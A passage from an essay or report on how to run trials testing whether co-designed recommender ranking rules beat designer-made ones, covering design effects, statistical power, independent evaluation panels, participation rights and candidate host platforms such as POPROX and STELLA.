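Statisticians describe this likeness with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is the share of all the variation in answers that comes from differences between workshops. With $m$ people in each workshop, the design effect is

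$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect for workshops of eight is 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4, so 96 people provide as much information as 40 independent people.

| Workshops | People in each | Total people | Design effect | Equivalent independent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
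| 12 | 8 | 96 | 2.4 | 40 |
| 12 | 16 | 192 | 4.0 | 48 |
| 24 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 80 |

Doubling the number of workshops doubles the information, but doubling the size of each workshop increases it by only a fifth. If responses from participants in the same workshop have a correlation of 0.2, twelve workshops could never provide more information than 60 independent participants, however many people attended.

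The project, not the user, is the unit of analysis for testing whether co-design usually leads to better ranking rules. Each project produces one rule, and its strengths and faults affect everyone who uses it. If a million listeners tried one co-designed rule and another million tried one designer-made rule, the company would know precisely which of the two did better. It would still know little about whether co-design usually leads to better rules, because it would have seen only one rule from each method.

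The trial is much smaller when counted in projects rather than users. Suppose users' average satisfaction, on a 100-point scale, has a standard deviation of 5 points across projects that used the same method. With twelve projects per method, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 48 projects per method. A first trial could therefore reliably detect only large benefits or harms, and detecting smaller ones would require combining several trials that used comparable measures.

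### Who decides which system is better

A small experiment shows how much can depend on the measure. *WatchLens* (2026), by Kim and Lee, describes an open-source platform for studying video recommendation and a four-day trial of it with 30 students. For two days, each video's page suggested others from the same category, and for the other two it suggested videos from all five categories on the site. Half of the students had the similar videos first, and the other half had the varied ones first. The median viewing time per session was 1,079 seconds with similar videos and 700 with varied ones.

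Similar videos were clearly better if success means viewing time. If a panel had defined success as the number of categories people see, varied videos would have won by design, whatever people watched. We can't tell from either measure which version the students were glad to have used.

A trial of co-design has the same circularity problem. If workshop participants write both the ranking rule and the measure of success, their system may score better only because it was built to suit that measure. Designers usually have the same advantage in ordinary A/B tests, because they choose the measure themselves.

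One remedy is a separate panel drawn from the same groups, with no members who took part in the workshops or interviews. Ekstrand and colleagues want the people affected by a system to assess any claim that it has achieved a social good, and a separate panel could do so without judging its own work. The panel would choose the measures before any ranker was built and would not know which method had produced which ranker. All 36 pairs would hear the same broad goals, but the panel would withhold the exact measures until the rankers were finished, so nobody could tune a ranker to them. Similarly, teams in a ranking challenge for social media could not see the outcome data while their rankers were running, according to the organisers' *notes from todays info session*.

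The panel might miss something that participants learned in their workshops, so the trial could keep the participants' own measures and report them separately, as in these invented scores out of 100.

| Measure | Designer-only | User research | Co-design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by workshop participants | 52 | 58 | 74 |
| Chosen by the separate panel | 60 | 66 | 67 |
| Satisfaction of users who took no part | 63 | 67 | 66 |

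Co-design does much better than user research on the participants' own measure and about as well on the other two. The organisers should find out why before they call the result a failure. Perhaps the participants cared about newcomers' exposure, which listeners can't see and the panel didn't think to measure. In that case, the gap would reflect a real benefit for newcomers.

A trial should follow both users and providers, including providers who took no part and those who lose ranking positions. It should also count the people who leave.

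Magana Arango and Shilton warn that participation is an expensive way to build trust, since direct participants may come to trust a system without the wider public doing so. To test Ekstrand and colleagues' hypothesis that participation builds trust, each service could truthfully tell a random half of its users how their ranker was made. If trust rises only among users who hear about the design workshops, the increase comes from what they were told rather than from the ranking itself. That might still be worthwhile, but a company could get the same effect by publicising a workshop whose advice it had ignored.

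### If participation is a right

Some people would object that participation shouldn't depend on the results of a trial, just as residents don't have to show that elections improve their town's roads before they can vote. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, argue that people affected by AI systems are entitled to help govern them. They call this a "power right" because it would let people influence a system's goals and acceptable risks, whereas a right to an explanation only lets them learn about a decision someone else has made.

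They offer four main arguments:

- Decisions that affect the public should include the people affected.
- Models that generalise from large datasets may miss the values of minorities, who should therefore help to design them.
- AI systems filter what people learn, so people need some control over them to form their own views.
- Society produces the data jointly and should share control over its use.

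The first and third arguments apply well to a dominant search engine or social feed, which people can't easily avoid. They are weaker for a folk club's feed, which a listener can close. The fourth fits recommenders closely, because they learn from users' clicks. None of the arguments depends on participation improving recommendations. But Mushkani and colleagues also say that participation can reduce bias, and that claim needs evidence.

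A trial would still be useful to someone who accepts such a right. A musician who takes part has little say if the facilitator misunderstands her or the engineer ignores her, so the first two tests matter on either view. The two views differ over the third test. If co-designed rankers turn out no better than others, someone who values participation only for its results should stop funding it. Someone who thinks participation is owed should continue, and would have a good reason to choose the cheapest method that records people's views accurately and acts on them.

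Evidence of harm would be harder to dismiss. Suppose eight participants choose a rule that takes most of their audience away from 300 musicians who weren't at the workshop. Those musicians have the same right to a say, but they didn't get one because they never heard about the workshop. A right to participate therefore doesn't entitle any particular panel to decide for everyone else.

Another objection is that standard tests suit local work badly. DeSmet and colleagues note that an experiment comparing design with and without participation may be impractical, because designers may learn what they should have held constant only after the work has begun. Fixed instructions can also prevent facilitators from responding to participants. In the Chicago workshops, for instance, some older adults found the coloured pencils insulting, and a good facilitator would have put them away even if the instructions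 called for them.

The trial can allow for this by fixing the purpose of each activity and leaving its form open. Every workshop might have to show participants the effects of a rule before they decide on it, but could do so with a wall chart, a spoken summary or printed lists. Random assignment cannot cover projects that a community starts itself, such as a collective founded by artists. Those projects need careful case studies, which can pass the first two tests even without a comparison group. In the trial, some pairs would work without any participants, as most people who build recommenders already do. This may seem unfair to the people left out, but they could have their own workshop afterward.

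### What to standardise

Magana Arango and Shilton call for better protocols for reporting participatory projects, covering how people took part, who held power and how design decisions were made. In their own search, they found that information about several countries' participatory projects, including the website for Colombia's AI policy, had disappeared between 2023 and 2024 after changes of government. This is one reason to keep such reports somewhere independent.

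A common report for recommenders could be short. The table below shows a suggested division between items that every project reports the same way and choices that belong to each community.

| | Reported in the same way everywhere | Decided locally |
|---|---|---|
| People | Numbers in each group, how they were found, pay, refusals and dropouts | Which groups have a stake, and who can speak for them |
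| Process | Hours, facilitators' experience, departures from the playbook | Language, place and activities |
| Decisions | What was open to change, what became of each suggestion, who had the final say | The goals, and the compromises between them |
| Outcomes | A few core measures, with results for people who took no part | Additional measures, and the limits that a ranker must stay within |

Every trial might measure a core set of outcomes: users' satisfaction, each provider group's exposure, the number of users and providers who leave, and how often participants give the same answer when asked twice. The ranking challenge collected the same outcomes for every team's ranker, including how many posts people saw and engaged with, how toxic the content was, and how many people dropped out. With a few shared measures, researchers can combine small trials that would be inconclusive on their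 own.

Even a core measure can be wrong for a particular application. More exposure is good for most musicians, but the dating app users who wrote their own measures wanted fewer views from people they had no interest in meeting. A project should be able to leave out a core measure if it gives a reason. Each project should also set its own thresholds, because a 10% share of exposure for newcomers might be generous in a catalogue that has few newcomers but far too low in one where they are the majority.

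### Where a trial could run

A trial of 36 rankers needs real users, which most university researchers don't have. For news, the most promising host is POPROX, which has been live since January 2025 and sends its subscribers a daily newsletter of Associated Press stories. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) explains that subscribers have already agreed to take part in research, so each new study doesn't have to recruit its own participants. Researchers can assign subsets of subscribers to different conditions, as *Conducting Recommender Systems User Studies Using POPROX* (2025) describes. They supply their own ranker, which could come from a co-design workshop.

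*POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab* reports a five-week study on the platform with 120 readers, in which changes to the ranking led people to see and read more varied news. If the trial split 120 readers among its nine news rankers, each ranker would have about 13. The platform's operators hope to eventually have about 10,000 subscribers, which would be more than 1,100 per ranker. Few subscribers answered the weekly surveys in the early months, so satisfaction would be hard to measure. Because every story comes from the Associated Press, the trial couldn't show what happens when publishers compete for readers.

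For archive search, the nearest equivalent is STELLA, open-source software that lets academic search services test outside rankers on their visitors. It can run ordinary A/B tests, or it can interleave two rankers' results in a single list and count the clicks on each ranker's results. Interleaving needs fewer users than an A/B test, but it can't show whether people would be satisfied with either ranker's complete list. Anyone can install STELLA, but each search service decides who may experiment on its visitors.

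For music, the library could use Informfully, an open-source platform that handles audio as well as text and video. The library already has the content and participants that researchers must supply themselves. Kim and Lee point out that Informfully records plays separately from the recommendations that led to them. Researchers have to match the two afterwards, and could credit a play to the wrong ranker if a list has changed in the meantime. WatchLens avoids this by recording the ranking method and the item's position with every event, so it might suit a trial with music videos. However, it runs on a single server, and Kim and Lee have not yet tested it with many simultaneous users.

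Validation would be hardest to arrange for job recommendation. A 2017 competition delivered recommendations from 18 research teams to more than 900,000 users of the career network XING, but it was temporary and open only to the 25 best teams from an earlier round on stored data. A co-designed ranker might fail in that earlier round because it predicted past behaviour less well, even if its participants had chosen to change that behaviour. A public employment service might be a better partner if it agreed in advance to run all nine rankers.

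All these hosts are free of some of the pressures on a commercial feed. Nobody at POPROX is likely to cancel a ranker because it reduces advertising revenue, so success there would not show that a company would keep a co-designed rule. Researchers can sometimes test rankers on commercial platforms from outside. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, give practical advice for such field experiments, but warn that experiments on feed algorithms are becoming harder to run. An outside experiment can change the order of posts for its volunteers, but it can't change which posts the company selects or what everyone else sees. The participants' rule would also disappear when the experiment ended, unless the company adopted it.
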